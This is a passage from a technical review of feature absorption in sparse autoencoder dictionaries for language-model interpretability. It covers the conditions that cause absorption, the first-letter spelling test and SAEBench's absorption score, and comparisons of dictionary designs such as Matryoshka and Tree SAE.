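A dictionary may also never have learned a concept, as with the phrase "make sure" in the smaller GPT-2 dictionary that Leask and colleagues studied. A probe can then find the concept in the model's activation, but the reconstruction leaves much of it out and no latent supplies it. In absorption, by contrast, the reconstruction contains the parent's direction, and ablation can identify the latent that supplied it. Dorrell's analysis shows that if an optimal dictionary has a latent for a parent but none for its child, it must mix some of the child into the parent's latent, which is also what the hedging experiment found.

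### What absorption requires

The toy experiments and proofs suggest three conditions for absorption: a hierarchy of features or something close to one, pressure towards sparsity, and an encoder that can differ from the decoder.

In a hierarchy, the child feature never appears without its parent, so the child's latent can always add the parent's direction without making an error. This merger needs no extra latent. A latent for two independent concepts, such as "blue square", would be an extra one, because the dictionary would still need latents for squares that aren't blue and blue things that aren't square.

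Absorption can occur even when the child feature doesn't always imply the parent. In another toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the child appeared with the parent 95% of the time and alone otherwise. The parent's latent still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. When a follow-up experiment made the sparsity penalty four times as strong, the parent's latent stopped firing on those inputs altogether. The merger now introduced some reconstruction error, because the merged latent also added some of the parent's direction when the child appeared alone.

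Weak correlation between concepts does not seem to be enough to cause absorption. *Feature Hedging* trained a toy dictionary with one latent for each of two correlated concepts, where the less common one appeared alongside the other about 40% of the time, and the dictionary recovered both correctly. In language, however, one concept often implies or nearly implies another. Dogs are animals, Paris is a city, and every word has a first letter, so a large dictionary will contain many candidates for absorption.

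In the proof, reconstruction is perfect at every value of $\delta$, so without a penalty on activity the loss would favor neither absorption nor separate latents. A limit on the number of active latents can also cause absorption. Chanin and colleagues found it in an autoencoder that kept only the largest activations in each batch of inputs, an average of two per input, when they trained it on data with 12 concepts. Each input contained an average of 2.14 concepts, slightly more than the autoencoder could represent separately. Merging the parent into the child lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit.

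In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that relies less on the penalty. They consider a dictionary in which one latent covers four dog breeds. They prove that if this pattern is possible, so is one in which a single breed has its own latent and the first latent covers the other three. They link such patterns to partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss. Training might get stuck at one of these even though a better solution exists. Their framework covers transcoders as well as sparse autoencoders.

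This disagreement affects how to fix absorption. If absorption is a suboptimal solution where training gets stuck, better training methods could help dictionaries avoid it. If it gives the lowest training loss, as Chanin and colleagues and Dorrell argue, better training would only reach it more reliably, and the objective or the design would have to change. The toy results support the second view, because a very small autoencoder on a simple task recovered independent concepts correctly and showed absorption only when the researchers introduced a hierarchy. Tang and colleagues show that absorption can persist without being the best solution, but they don't show that training tends toward it. Both effects could be present in large dictionaries.

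Absorption requires an encoder that can differ from its decoder. The parent's latent needs an input direction that avoids the child and an output direction that doesn't. The child's latent must detect only the child but add both concepts to the output. Tying the weights forces each latent to use the same direction for input and output. A latent that outputs both concepts would then respond partly to the parent alone, so it would pick out the child less cleanly. In follow-up toy experiments with tied weights, absorption disappeared and the autoencoder recovered the true directions.

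Tying the weights also worked when the researchers put ten concepts into nine dimensions, which forced the concepts' directions to overlap, but it left some reconstruction error in that case. They had not tried it on a dictionary for a real language model.

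## How the first-letter spelling test measures absorption

Measuring absorption in a real language model requires a concept that researchers can label correctly on every input. Chanin and colleagues used first letters, as they did for counting splits, because this gave them correct labels for the model's whole vocabulary.

The test also requires that the model know the first letters, since otherwise there would be nothing for an inactive latent to fail to detect. When Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B ten solved examples before each question, it named first letters accurately for both short and long tokens, though its accuracy at spelling whole tokens fell as the tokens got longer.

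### The prompt and the probes

The test uses tokens that contain only English letters, with or without a space in front. Each token goes into a prompt built from this template:

```
{token} has the first letter: {capital letter}
```

A prompt might give two solved examples, "tartan" with T and "mirth" with M, then end with "dog has the first letter:". The model should continue with D. Chanin and colleagues measured the residual stream at the token "dog", several tokens before the model answers.

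The test uses 80% of the tokens to train a linear probe for each letter and the other 20% for all evaluations. If a probe correctly classifies a token as starting with S, the model's activation contains that information, so it was available for a latent for S to detect.

To run ablations, the researchers had to insert the dictionary into the model. An imperfect reconstruction would change the model's answers before they zeroed any latent, so they added the reconstruction error back in to ensure that any change came from the ablation.

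### The original absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues calculate the absorption rate separately for each letter:

1. Find the main latents for the letter with k-sparse probing, adding a latent whenever it passes the 0.03 test for a split.
2. Collect the test tokens that the letter's probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
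3. On each of these tokens, estimate how much the model's answer would suffer from zeroing each latent.
4. Take the latent with the largest effect. Count the token as absorbed if this latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe direction and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens starting with the letter that the probe classified correctly.

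The effect in the third step is the drop in the same gap as in the "short" experiment,

$$m=g_y-\frac{1}{25}\sum_{l\neq y}g_l,$$

where $g_l$ is the model's score for the letter $l$ as the next token and $y$ is the correct letter. Zeroing every latent in turn would require a separate run of the model for each one. The researchers instead used integrated gradients, which estimates the effects by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual activations. They also tried comparing the correct letter with the highest-scoring wrong letter instead of the average one. On the first four layers this gave nearly the same curve, with slightly higher absorption rates.

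The absorption rate can be low even when the main latents have poor recall. Suppose the probe recognizes 1,000 tokens that start with S, and the main latents do not activate on 120 of them. If ablation identifies a single dominant latent, aligned with the probe, on 30 of those 120, the absorption rate is 3%. The main latents miss 12% of the tokens, so absorption as defined here explains only a quarter of their misses.

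Chanin and colleagues chose both thresholds by inspecting individual cases. The cosine similarity threshold mainly saves time by ruling out latents with no visible connection to the letter before the slow ablations. They expected any value between 0 and 0.05 to work about equally well, since most of the absorbing latents they found had similarities of 0.05 to 0.15. They considered any threshold from 0.5 to 3.0 reasonable for the lead over the runner-up, and the latent for "short" passed easily.

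### Why the rate stops at layer 17 and runs low

To answer the question about "dog", the model has to move information from that token to the end of the prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, attention does this at around layer 18. Chanin and colleagues located the transfer by patching, or replacing activations at particular layers and tokens to see how the answer changes. Once the information about the first letter has moved, changing the activation at "dog" has almost no effect on the answer, so ablation there would not detect absorption even if it were common in the dictionary.

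The rate therefore covers only layers 0 to 17 of the model's 26. Chanin and colleagues believe absorption continues in the later layers, but ablation at the original token can't show that the model uses the absorbing latents there.

They also consider the rate an underestimate in the layers where it works. Two latents may together replace a main latent that doesn't fire, with effects of, say, 3.0 and 2.5. The larger effect doesn't exceed the other by 1.0, so the test doesn't count the token. The test also misses partial absorption, because its second step discards any token on which a main latent fires, however weakly.

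These strict rules suited the 2024 study's purpose of establishing that absorption occurs in real dictionaries, but they are less suitable for ranking dictionaries. If one dictionary concentrates absorption in single latents and another spreads the same amount over pairs, the second will have a lower absorption rate without being any better at detecting letters.

### From ablation to projection

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a benchmark that other researchers could apply at every layer, so SAEBench replaces ablation with projection onto the probe direction. This measures how much of the "starts with S" direction each latent adds to the reconstruction, whether or not the model later uses it. Ablation would still have worked for their own Gemma dictionaries, which come from layer 12.

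Chanin and colleagues had already sketched this alternative. They also noted that ablation is slow and requires a task the model can perform reliably by producing a single token. Speed matters in a suite meant for hundreds of dictionaries. Even with projection, the absorption test takes about 26 minutes per dictionary on a consumer graphics card, after 33 minutes of preparation.

Karvonen and colleagues released the first version of the SAEBench measure in December 2024, and it was similar to the original. It applied to tokens that the probe classified correctly and the main latents did not. Such a token counted as absorbed if one other latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe direction and supplied at least 40% of the activation's projection onto that direction.

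Manual inspection then showed that this kind of all-or-nothing rule missed many cases of absorption. In some dictionaries, most cases were partial, shared among several latents, or both. The published version of SAEBench therefore gives each token a score between 0 and 1.

### The absorption score

Let $x$ be the model's activation on a token and $w$ the probe direction for the token's first letter, scaled to length 1. A latent with activation $h_i$ and output direction $d_i$ contributes $h_i\,(d_i\cdot w)$ to the reconstruction along the probe direction. Three quantities determine the score:

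$$r=x\cdot w,\qquad M=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{main}}h_i\,(d_i\cdot w),\qquad A=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{absorbing}}h_i\,(d_i\cdot w).$$

Here $r$ is the amount of the letter's direction in the model's own activation, $M$ is the amount that the main latents supply, and $A$ is the amount that the absorbing latents supply. A token can have a score above zero only if it meets three conditions:

1. The probe classifies its first letter correctly. Karvonen and colleagues argue that it would be unfair to expect the main latents to detect a letter that the probe cannot.
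2. The main latents supply less than the activation contains, so $M<r$.
3. The absorbing latents supply at least a minimum share of the activation's projection, so $A/r\ge\tau$, where $\tau$ is that minimum.

A latent can count as absorbing only if it is not a main latent, its contribution is positive, and its cosine similarity with the probe direction reaches a set minimum. A further setting limits how many absorbing latents may count on one token, starting with those that contribute most. For tokens that meet all three conditions,

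$$\text{absorption score}=\frac{A}{A+M}.$$

Every other token scores zero. The score for a letter is the average over all test tokens that its probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the activation on "snake" has a projection of 10 onto the direction for S. The main latents supply 2, and a few other latents, including one for reptiles, supply 7, which is 70% of the projection. The score is $7/(7+2)=7/9$, or about 0.78. The original absorption rate would not count this token, because the main latents are active.

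The score leaves out any part of the letter's direction that no latent supplies. On "snake", the latents in the formula account for 9 of the 10 units, and the missing unit does not affect the score. Neither sum includes the dictionary's bias $b_D$, although it can add to the reconstruction along the probe direction.

### What the published settings let through

The formula is stricter or more lenient depending on its settings, and Karvonen and colleagues published very lenient ones:

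| | December 2024 version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| **Main latents** | Must fail to classify the token | Must supply less than the activation contains |
| **Minimum cosine similarity** | 0.025 | −1 |
| **Minimum share of the projection** | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Absorbing latents on one token** | One | No limit |

A minimum cosine similarity of −1 excludes nothing, because no cosine can be lower. A minimum share of zero also excludes nothing, because $A$ includes only positive contributions. For a token that the probe classifies correctly, the only remaining test is whether the main latents fall short. If they do, any positive contribution from another latent counts as absorption, however small or accidental.

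The word "silver" might also have a projection of 10. The main latents supply 9, so anyone inspecting them would conclude that they had detected the S. Thirty unrelated latents are also active, and each points very slightly towards the probe direction and adds 0.05, for a total of 1.5. Another thirty point slightly away from it and subtract the same amount. The unrelated latents have no net effect on the reconstruction along this direction, but the score counts only the positive ones, so it is $1.5/(1.5+9)$, or 0.14.

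The main latents might instead be inactive, as on "sofa", while the same unrelated latents are active. Their small contributions cancel, so the reconstruction has no component along the letter's direction. The dictionary does not represent the S in "sofa" at all, and no latent has absorbed it. The score is still $1.5/(1.5+0)=1$, the highest possible.

| Token | Projection of the activation | From the main latents | Positive contributions from other latents | Score with published settings | Score with a minimum share of 0.4 |
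|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "snake" | 10 | 2 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| "silver" | 10 | 9 | 1.5 | 0.14 | 0 |
| "sofa" | 10 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

The condition on the main latents also makes the score change abruptly. On "silver", the score would be 0.13 if the main latents supplied 9.99 and zero if they supplied 10.01, even though nobody looking at the latents would notice the difference.

These tokens are invented and show only what can happen under the formula. In practice, the effect of stray contributions depends on how many latents are active and how their directions overlap with the probe's. A less sparse dictionary has more active latents on each token, so small positive contributions have more chances to accumulate.

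A higher minimum share would miss some partial absorption. With $\tau$ at 0.4, a token would score zero if the main latents supplied 65% of the direction and other latents supplied the remaining 35%, although this is partial absorption of the kind that appeared in the toy experiments. Chanin and colleagues discussed this trade-off when they proposed variants of their measure. They suggested that a measure including partial absorption gives a better sense of the overall level, while one that requires the main latents to be silent is better for judging whether a latent can serve as a classifier.

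### The three outputs of the software

SAEBench's software produces more than one number for each letter. Hugging Face's results file for *gemma-2-2b-res-snap-matryoshka-dc* (2025) shows its format. Hugging Face is a site for sharing models and data, and the file covers a dictionary with 32,768 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. It contains three main outputs:

- **Absorption fraction** is the average of the token scores for a letter, and corresponds to the absorption score in the SAEBench paper.
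- **Full absorption rate** is the number of "full absorptions" divided by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly. It is an all-or-nothing count, apparently a successor to the original absorption rate that uses projection instead of ablation.
- **Number of split features** is the number of main latents for the letter, so a value of 1 means that the test found no split.

The examples below come from that file and from Hugging Face's results file for *gemma-2-2b-res-matryoshka-dc* (2025), which covers a dictionary of the same size for layer 0:

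| Layer and letter | Tokens the probe classified correctly | Main latents | Absorption fraction | Full absorptions | Full absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12, S | 2,860 | 1 | 0.084 | 160 | 0.056 |
| Layer 12, V | 795 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.005 |
| Layer 0, L | 1,188 | 2 | 0.490 | 203 | 0.171 |
| Layer 0, P | 2,346 | 1 | 0.214 | 576 | 0.246 |

For L, the absorption fraction is almost three times the full absorption rate. The fraction is usually higher because partial and shared absorption raise it without necessarily adding to the count of full absorption cases.

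The results for V and P are harder to explain because their absorption fractions are lower than their full absorption rates. V's fraction is exactly zero, although the software counted four full absorptions. The published formula gives a token a score of 1 if the main latents are inactive on it and another latent supplies the letter's direction, so a letter's absorption fraction should be at least as high as its full absorption rate. In the layer-12 file, six letters have a fraction below the full absorption rate.

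The most likely explanation is that the software used stricter limits for the fraction than the published settings, and different limits for full absorption. According to the *SAE Bench* page on PyPI, the default configuration reproduces the paper's settings. But the configuration recorded in the two files lists only the 0.03 threshold for splits and a maximum $k$ of 10, and omits the minimum share, the minimum cosine similarity and the number of absorbing latents. Two dictionaries with the same recorded configuration could therefore have been scored with different versions of the rule.

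This matters for the "silver" and "sofa" problem. If stricter limits applied, stray contributions may have had little influence on these results. An absorption fraction of exactly zero over 795 tokens would be surprising if every small contribution counted. Anyone comparing scores from different sources would need to know which version of the code produced each one.

The software also averages over letters, weighting each equally, to get a single value for the dictionary. In the layer-12 file, X has 103 tokens and S has 2,860, but both count equally towards the mean absorption fraction of 0.052. The layer-0 mean of 0.226 includes fractions as different as 0.84 for O and 0.003 for Q.

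The SAEBench paper reports the absorption fraction but plots one minus this score, so that higher values are better, as in the other metrics. The layer-12 dictionary would appear at 0.948 and the layer-0 dictionary at 0.774. Chanin and colleagues plot their absorption rate without this reversal, so a rising curve means more absorption in their graphs but less in SAEBench's.

### Where ablation and projection disagree

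Replacing ablation with projection made the test usable at every layer, but removed the evidence that the model relies on the absorbing latent. Jakub Dvořák tested whether this matters in a self-published audit, *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* He applied both kinds of measure to a new concept, whether a word is capitalized. His projection measure counted tokens on which one latent other than the main ones dominated the projection, so it is closer to SAEBench's full absorption score than to its absorption fraction score.

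Projection flagged 12% of 130 tokens in Gemma-2-2B. It flagged 3% when a random direction replaced the probe direction, so part of the result may be chance alignment. Ablation found no absorption on any of 727 candidate tokens in the same model or 273 in the larger Gemma-2-9B. The larger model identified capitalized words with 91% accuracy, so inability to do the task doesn't explain the zeros. Nor does the choice of too late a layer, since ablation did detect absorption in spelling at the same layer.

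Dvořák suggests that the dictionary spreads capitalization over several latents. The largest of them can dominate the projection even though the model does not depend on that latent alone. If so, projection overstates absorption for some concepts. However, the ablation rule cannot count absorption shared by several latents, so it would also find nothing if such sharing were common. The result is stronger evidence that the measures can disagree than evidence of which one is right.

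The ablation-based absorption rate has its own weakness, because it depends partly on how well the prompt gets the model to do the spelling task, even when the dictionary stays the same. When Dvořák gave the model fewer or misleading examples, its accuracy at naming letters fell from 97% to 53% and the ablation-based rate fell from 3.0% to 1.1%. The projection-based rate stayed near 60%.

The audit covers one family of models, one type of dictionary and only one new concept with enough tokens for a reliable estimate. Other researchers would need to repeat it with more concepts to establish how often projection finds absorption that ablation does not.

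## What absorption scores show across dictionaries, and how far to trust them

Before measuring absorption, Chanin and colleagues checked how well single latents detect first letters. For each letter, they took the Gemma Scope latent whose input direction best matched that letter's probe and compared the two as classifiers. No dictionary's latents matched the probes' average F1. Some gap is unsurprising, because a probe learns from labels and can use the whole activation, and because splitting a letter between two latents lowers each latent's score.

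Latents in sparse dictionaries tended to have high precision and low recall, while those in dense dictionaries showed the reverse. Average F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because the results also varied by letter.

### Sparsity and width

Absorption would explain the low recall in sparse dictionaries, and the absorption rate does rise as L0 falls. The rate is also higher in the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000. Chanin and colleagues saw no clear trend across layers.

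These results appear mostly as curves, but Dvořák's unreviewed post gives some figures for layer-12 Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 latents. The absorption rate he measured fell from 12.7% at an L0 of 22 to 1.0% at an L0 of 445. These rates were about a third of those in SAEBench for dictionaries of a similar design, which he attributes to the Gemma Scope dictionaries being better trained. If he is right, scores for dictionaries from different sources partly reflect how well each was trained.

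Chanin and colleagues found absorption outside Gemma too, in dictionaries they trained on the first layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They found it in all of the several hundred language-model dictionaries they tested, but most of these came from Gemma Scope and shared one design.

SAEBench is a better comparison of designs because Karvonen and colleagues trained all seven on the same data in the same order. Absorption increased for every design as width grew from 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly for Matryoshka. It also increased with width in Gemma Scope dictionaries of up to a million latents, for both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

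Reconstruction and automated interpretability generally improved with width. A researcher who chose a dictionary by those two measures would tend to pick a wide one, whose latents are easier to describe but more likely to have unexplained gaps in when they fire.

Karvonen and colleagues trained every dictionary on 500 million tokens, whatever its width, so the widest had the fewest training tokens per latent. This could account for some of the trend. However, when they scored dictionaries of about 16,000 latents during training, many metrics had reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens.

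The trends with L0 and width are the most reliable findings about absorption, because the ablation and projection measures agree on them. The lenient settings in SAEBench are unlikely to have created the trend with L0, because stray positive contributions would make dense dictionaries score worse, and they actually score better.

A lower absorption score doesn't make a dense dictionary better overall. Its latents fire on more of the words that start with S, but also on more words that don't, and the score doesn't count these false positives.

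### Spurious correlation removal and splitting

Width has a similar effect on spurious correlation removal (SCR), another of the SAEBench metrics. In one version of this test, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so it learns to rely on gender as well as profession. They then zero the 20 latents most relevant to gender and test the classifier on professors and nurses of both genders. The score is

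$$\text{SCR}=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}}-A_{\text{before}}},$$

where $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the classifier's accuracy before and after the latents are zeroed, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 70% to 82% and the best possible is 95%, the score is 12/25, or 0.48.

SCR scores fell for most designs as dictionaries got wider, but generally rose for Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that feature splitting is responsible. If a narrow dictionary has ten latents for gender and a wide one has 60, zeroing 20 latents removes all of the concept from the narrow dictionary but only part of it from the wide one.

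Karvonen and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence is indirect. They repeated the comparison with budgets from 5 to 500 latents and still saw a decline for most designs. But both widths had the same budget in each comparison, so the results don't show whether a dictionary four times as wide would score as well if four times as many latents were zeroed. The original ReLU design had the lowest scores, but they improved with width in this analysis, even though nothing in its training prevents splitting. They also acknowledge that absorption is another possible cause, because some of the gender information could be in latents that appear to be about something else.

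### How Matryoshka training reduces absorption

A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, is a set of nested dictionaries. The smallest might contain the first 2,000 latents, the next the first 8,000, and the largest all of them. Each must reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the main part of the loss as

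$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m}\left(\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert_2^2+\lambda S_m\right),$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ is the sparsity penalty on them. Versions that keep only the largest activations have no penalty term. Because the early latents belong to every dictionary in the set, training encourages them to represent common, general concepts.

The toy example of a parent $p$ and child $c$ shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose that the parent's latent is in the inner dictionary and the child's latent is only in the outer one. When both concepts are present, the input is $p+c$:

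| | Squared error, inner dictionary | Squared error, outer dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent's latent fires** | 1 (the child is missing) | 0 |
| **Child's latent has absorbed the parent** | 2 (both are missing) | 0 |

In an ordinary dictionary, absorption reduces activity without increasing reconstruction error, but here it doubles the inner dictionary's error on these inputs. It is therefore advantageous only if the pressure towards sparsity outweighs the added error.

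The protection works only if at least one nested dictionary includes the parent's latent but not the child's. If both latents are among the first 2,000, no such dictionary exists, and training favors absorption as much as before. This may be one reason Matryoshka dictionaries still show some absorption.

Avoiding absorption has drawbacks. The outer dictionary uses two latents where an ordinary dictionary would use one, which leaves fewer for everything else at the same L0. The inner dictionary can also lower its error by tilting the parent's latent towards the child, which is called feature hedging. If the parent occurs in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, the best single direction for the inner dictionary is about 13 degrees from the parent's true direction.

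In SAEBench, Matryoshka had the best absorption scores, but at an L0 below 100 it reconstructed activations less well than several other designs. Between 100 and 500, most designs reconstructed about equally well. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka led by 30% to 40% on absorption and SCR, which is large compared with the gaps on most other metrics. Its advantage was clearest at an L0 of 40 to 200, and above 200 it was often no better than the rest.

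Good reconstruction did not predict low absorption among the other designs either. Gated autoencoders, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, reconstructed better than p-annealing autoencoders, whose sparsity penalty changes form during training. But the p-annealing autoencoders consistently showed less absorption.

### Tree SAE and Subspace-Aware SAE

Tree SAE addresses absorption more directly by letting a specific latent fire only when its parent does. If the latent for "short" is a child of the latent for "starts with S", the parent must be active whenever the child is. But each latent has only one direct parent, and the "short" latent could equally well belong under a latent for adjectives or for words about size. The tree then wouldn't ensure that the S latent fires on "short".

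Cao and colleagues compared Tree SAE with other designs on GPT-2 Small, using dictionaries of about 24,000 latents. Tree SAE and Matryoshka had similar absorption scores, and both scored much better than a standard dictionary that keeps the $k$ largest activations. Tree SAE reconstructed activations better than the other two, but more of its latents never fired.

At about 6,000 latents, Tree SAE had less absorption than Matryoshka, and at 49,000 the two were roughly equal. Cao and colleagues raised L0 from 8 to 64 in proportion to width in this experiment, so the change can't be attributed to width alone.

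They also tested matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. Other researchers had proposed this method for learning hierarchies. It had the best reconstruction among the designs tested, but more absorption than the standard dictionary.

The Subspace-Aware SAE is the design from Dalili and Mahdavi in which each unit is a group of several directions. Its absorption scores are much lower than those of the dictionaries they compared it with:

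| Test | Comparison dictionary | Subspace-Aware SAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, first letters, full absorption | 21.4% (BatchTopK, best of three) | 8.7% |
| GPT-2 Small, ten concept families, mean absorption | 46.4% (Matryoshka, best of three) | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B, first letters, mean absorption | 66.1% (an earlier ReLU dictionary) | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B, first letters, full absorption | 17.0% (the same dictionary) | 4.4% |

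BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs instead of a fixed number for each token. The GPT-2 dictionaries had the same number of directions, the same training data and the same target L0. The Mistral comparison is weaker because it used a dictionary that other researchers had trained.

The first-letter results compare units fairly because Dalili and Mahdavi scored each direction separately for every design. For the concept families, such as months and animals, they scored a group of six directions as one unit but scored ordinary latents individually. A unit with six directions can represent more of a family before other units are needed.

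Shrinking the groups from six directions to two raised absorption on the concept families from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to Matryoshka's score, but raised mean absorption on first letters only from 11.3% to 13.9%. Group size therefore accounts for much of the advantage on concept families but little of the advantage on first letters.

This design also reconstructs less accurately. It recovered 98.7% of GPT-2's predictive performance, compared with 99.6% to 99.7% for the three ordinary designs, so its loss was about three to four times as large.

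Results for Matryoshka also differ across these experiments. It had less absorption than the standard designs in SAEBench and in Cao and colleagues' tests, but in Dalili and Mahdavi's first-letter test, BatchTopK had less full absorption than Matryoshka. Dalili and Mahdavi's dictionaries had an L0 of 120 and came from layer 7, whereas Cao and colleagues used an L0 of 32 to 80 and layer 5. It isn't clear whether those differences explain the reversal.

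### What a first-letter score can say about other concepts

The amount of absorption on first letters might be a poor guide to the amount on other concepts, because first letters are unusual. Each letter applies to hundreds or thousands of tokens that have little else in common, and any of those tokens could have its own latent that absorbs the letter. A concept such as "weekday" has far fewer members, and they are similar in meaning.

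The few results for other concepts are mixed. Dvořák found a curve of the same shape for last letters, so the effect isn't limited to the start of a word, but last letters still concern spelling. For capitalization, his projection measure flagged 12% of tokens, compared with 53% for first letters. The concept families in Dalili and Mahdavi's study had more absorption than first letters in ordinary GPT-2 dictionaries, but those tests used words in natural text, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

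Capitalization is also the case where projection flagged some tokens and ablation flagged none. The projection result of 12% is weaker than it first appears, because Dvořák's 95% confidence interval for it (about 8% to 19%) just overlaps the interval for a random direction (1% to 8%). He also tested other properties, such as common suffixes, but had only 9 to 33 tokens for each.

The finding that ablation shows no absorption is better supported. When he lowered the model's accuracy at naming first letters to about 90%, close to its accuracy on capitalization, ablation still found absorption in spelling on roughly 2% to 3% of tokens. One unreviewed post is too little evidence to reject the projection measure, but it is a reason to confirm important cases by ablation, particularly for concepts other than spelling.

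### How the probe and the main latents affect the score

An absorption score depends on the probe as well as the dictionary. Probes can learn cues that merely correlate with a concept. If many of the training words that start with S were also plural, the probe direction might point partly towards plurals. A latent for plural words could then contribute along that direction, and SAEBench could count it as absorbing the letter S. Scoring only tokens the probe classifies correctly doesn't prevent this, since a probe can classify a token correctly even when its direction is slightly wrong.

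The choice of main latents also matters, because the test can count ordinary splitting as absorption. In the earlier example of a dictionary that splits L by case, if 15 of the 100 test tokens are capitalized, the latent for capitalized tokens counts as a split, so both latents are main latents and there is no absorption. With the same latents but only five capitalized tokens, the capital latent no longer counts as a split. It then appears to absorb the letter on all five, giving an absorption score of 0.05.

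Wider dictionaries probably have more of these small splits, so some of the increase in absorption with width may be splitting that the test miscounts as absorption. The original absorption rate uses the same 0.03 threshold and has the same weakness. A more lenient threshold would detect more splits, but it might also count the latent for a single common word as a main latent, which would hide real absorption.

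### Small models and noisy scores

Karvonen and colleagues also ran SAEBench on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model than Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction results were consistent between the two models, but absorption and the other metrics based on labelled concepts showed substantially different patterns. For example, Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia. They think small models represent spelling, professions and demographic groups less reliably, and they based their main conclusions on Gemma.

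All of the Tree SAE results above and most of the Subspace-Aware ones come from GPT-2 Small, which is about the same size as Pythia-160M. Those comparisons would be more convincing if other researchers repeated them on larger models.

Small differences between scores may also be due to chance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that SAEBench metrics vary substantially between training runs, which makes small improvements in a design hard to detect. Dalili and Mahdavi trained each of their GPT-2 dictionaries three times. For the standard design that keeps the $k$ largest activations, mean absorption on the concept families was 53%, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. In a single run, that design could have scored much better or much worse than Matryoshka.

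### Tests with known concepts

SynthSAEBench avoids many of these problems by using artificial activations built from known concepts, as the four-concept toy experiment did. It is much larger, with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 concepts present in each input. About two thirds of the concepts form 128 trees. A child concept can be present only when its parent is, and two children of the same parent never occur together.

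Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on this data and matched each latent to the concept whose direction it resembled most. Matryoshka dictionaries detected concepts best, peaking at an average F1 of about 0.88. Supervised probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts, so the two averages don't cover exactly the same concepts. Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, as in Gemma Scope. Matching pursuit again gave very good reconstruction but poor latents.

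Every concept in this data is a single direction, as the dictionaries assume, so concepts that need several dimensions can't explain why the latents do worse than the probes.

The benchmark's standard measures cover reconstruction, recovery of the true directions, precision and recall, and sparsity. None isolates absorption, so an F1 of 0.88 may reflect several faults. Hedging is probably one of them, because the data contains four times as many concepts as the dictionary has latents.

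The same data would allow a direct test of absorption without a probe or a spelling task. A researcher could take the latent for a parent concept, find the inputs where the concept is present but the latent is inactive, and check whether they all contain the same child concept. The researcher could then check whether the output direction of the child's latent includes the parent's direction.

Running SAEBench's projection measure on the same inputs would show how many of the cases it flags are real and which settings work best. It could also show how often the measure counts ordinary splits as absorption. The amount of absorption would be harder to generalize to language models, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to choose the depth of the trees and the strength of the correlations without knowing the true values in a real model.

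## Polysemantic neurons and the claim that absorption has no neuron counterpart

Some researchers cite absorption as a reason to study neurons instead of dictionaries. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that learned features suffer from splitting and absorption, "leading to polysemanticity", and list this among the drawbacks of using them. They treat splitting, absorption and polysemanticity as one problem, but these are three different relations between units and concepts.

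### Three relations between units and concepts

In polysemanticity, one unit serves several unrelated concepts. A neuron that fires on words starting with S and also on dates is an example.

Feature splitting and distributed codes both use several units to represent one concept. In splitting, each unit covers some of the concept's cases, as with the uppercase and lowercase latents for L. In a distributed code, the units fire together, and only their combined activity identifies the concept.

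Absorption occurs when a unit that otherwise tracks a concept doesn't activate on some instances of it, and another unit that seems to track something narrower represents the concept in those instances.

Polysemanticity and distributed codes often occur together. In one toy network that Elhage and colleagues trained, five neurons had to represent ten features, each present at most 4% of the time, and the network used a pair of neurons for each feature. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if every feature has its own pair, each neuron helps represent four features. This code has no absorption as long as both neurons in a pair respond whenever their feature is present.

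Arora and colleagues' remark is partly right, because an absorbing latent mixes concepts in its output. The latent for "short" adds both the word's meaning and the letter S to the reconstruction. But both are true of the word "short", so the output is correct every time the latent fires. A polysemantic neuron that fires on both S-words and dates adds the same output direction in both cases. On dates, other neurons must cancel the unwanted part, or later layers must work despite it.

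### Measuring polysemanticity

Reading the passages that activate a neuron most strongly is the simplest way to find out what it responds to, but it can be misleading, as Gurnee and colleagues showed in 2023. They searched the Pythia language models for neurons that detect any of 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and ignore phrases containing only one of the two words. They found many that did this almost perfectly. On a much wider range of text, however, the same neurons fired on many different unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so reading only those 20 passages would miss nearly everything else the neuron does.

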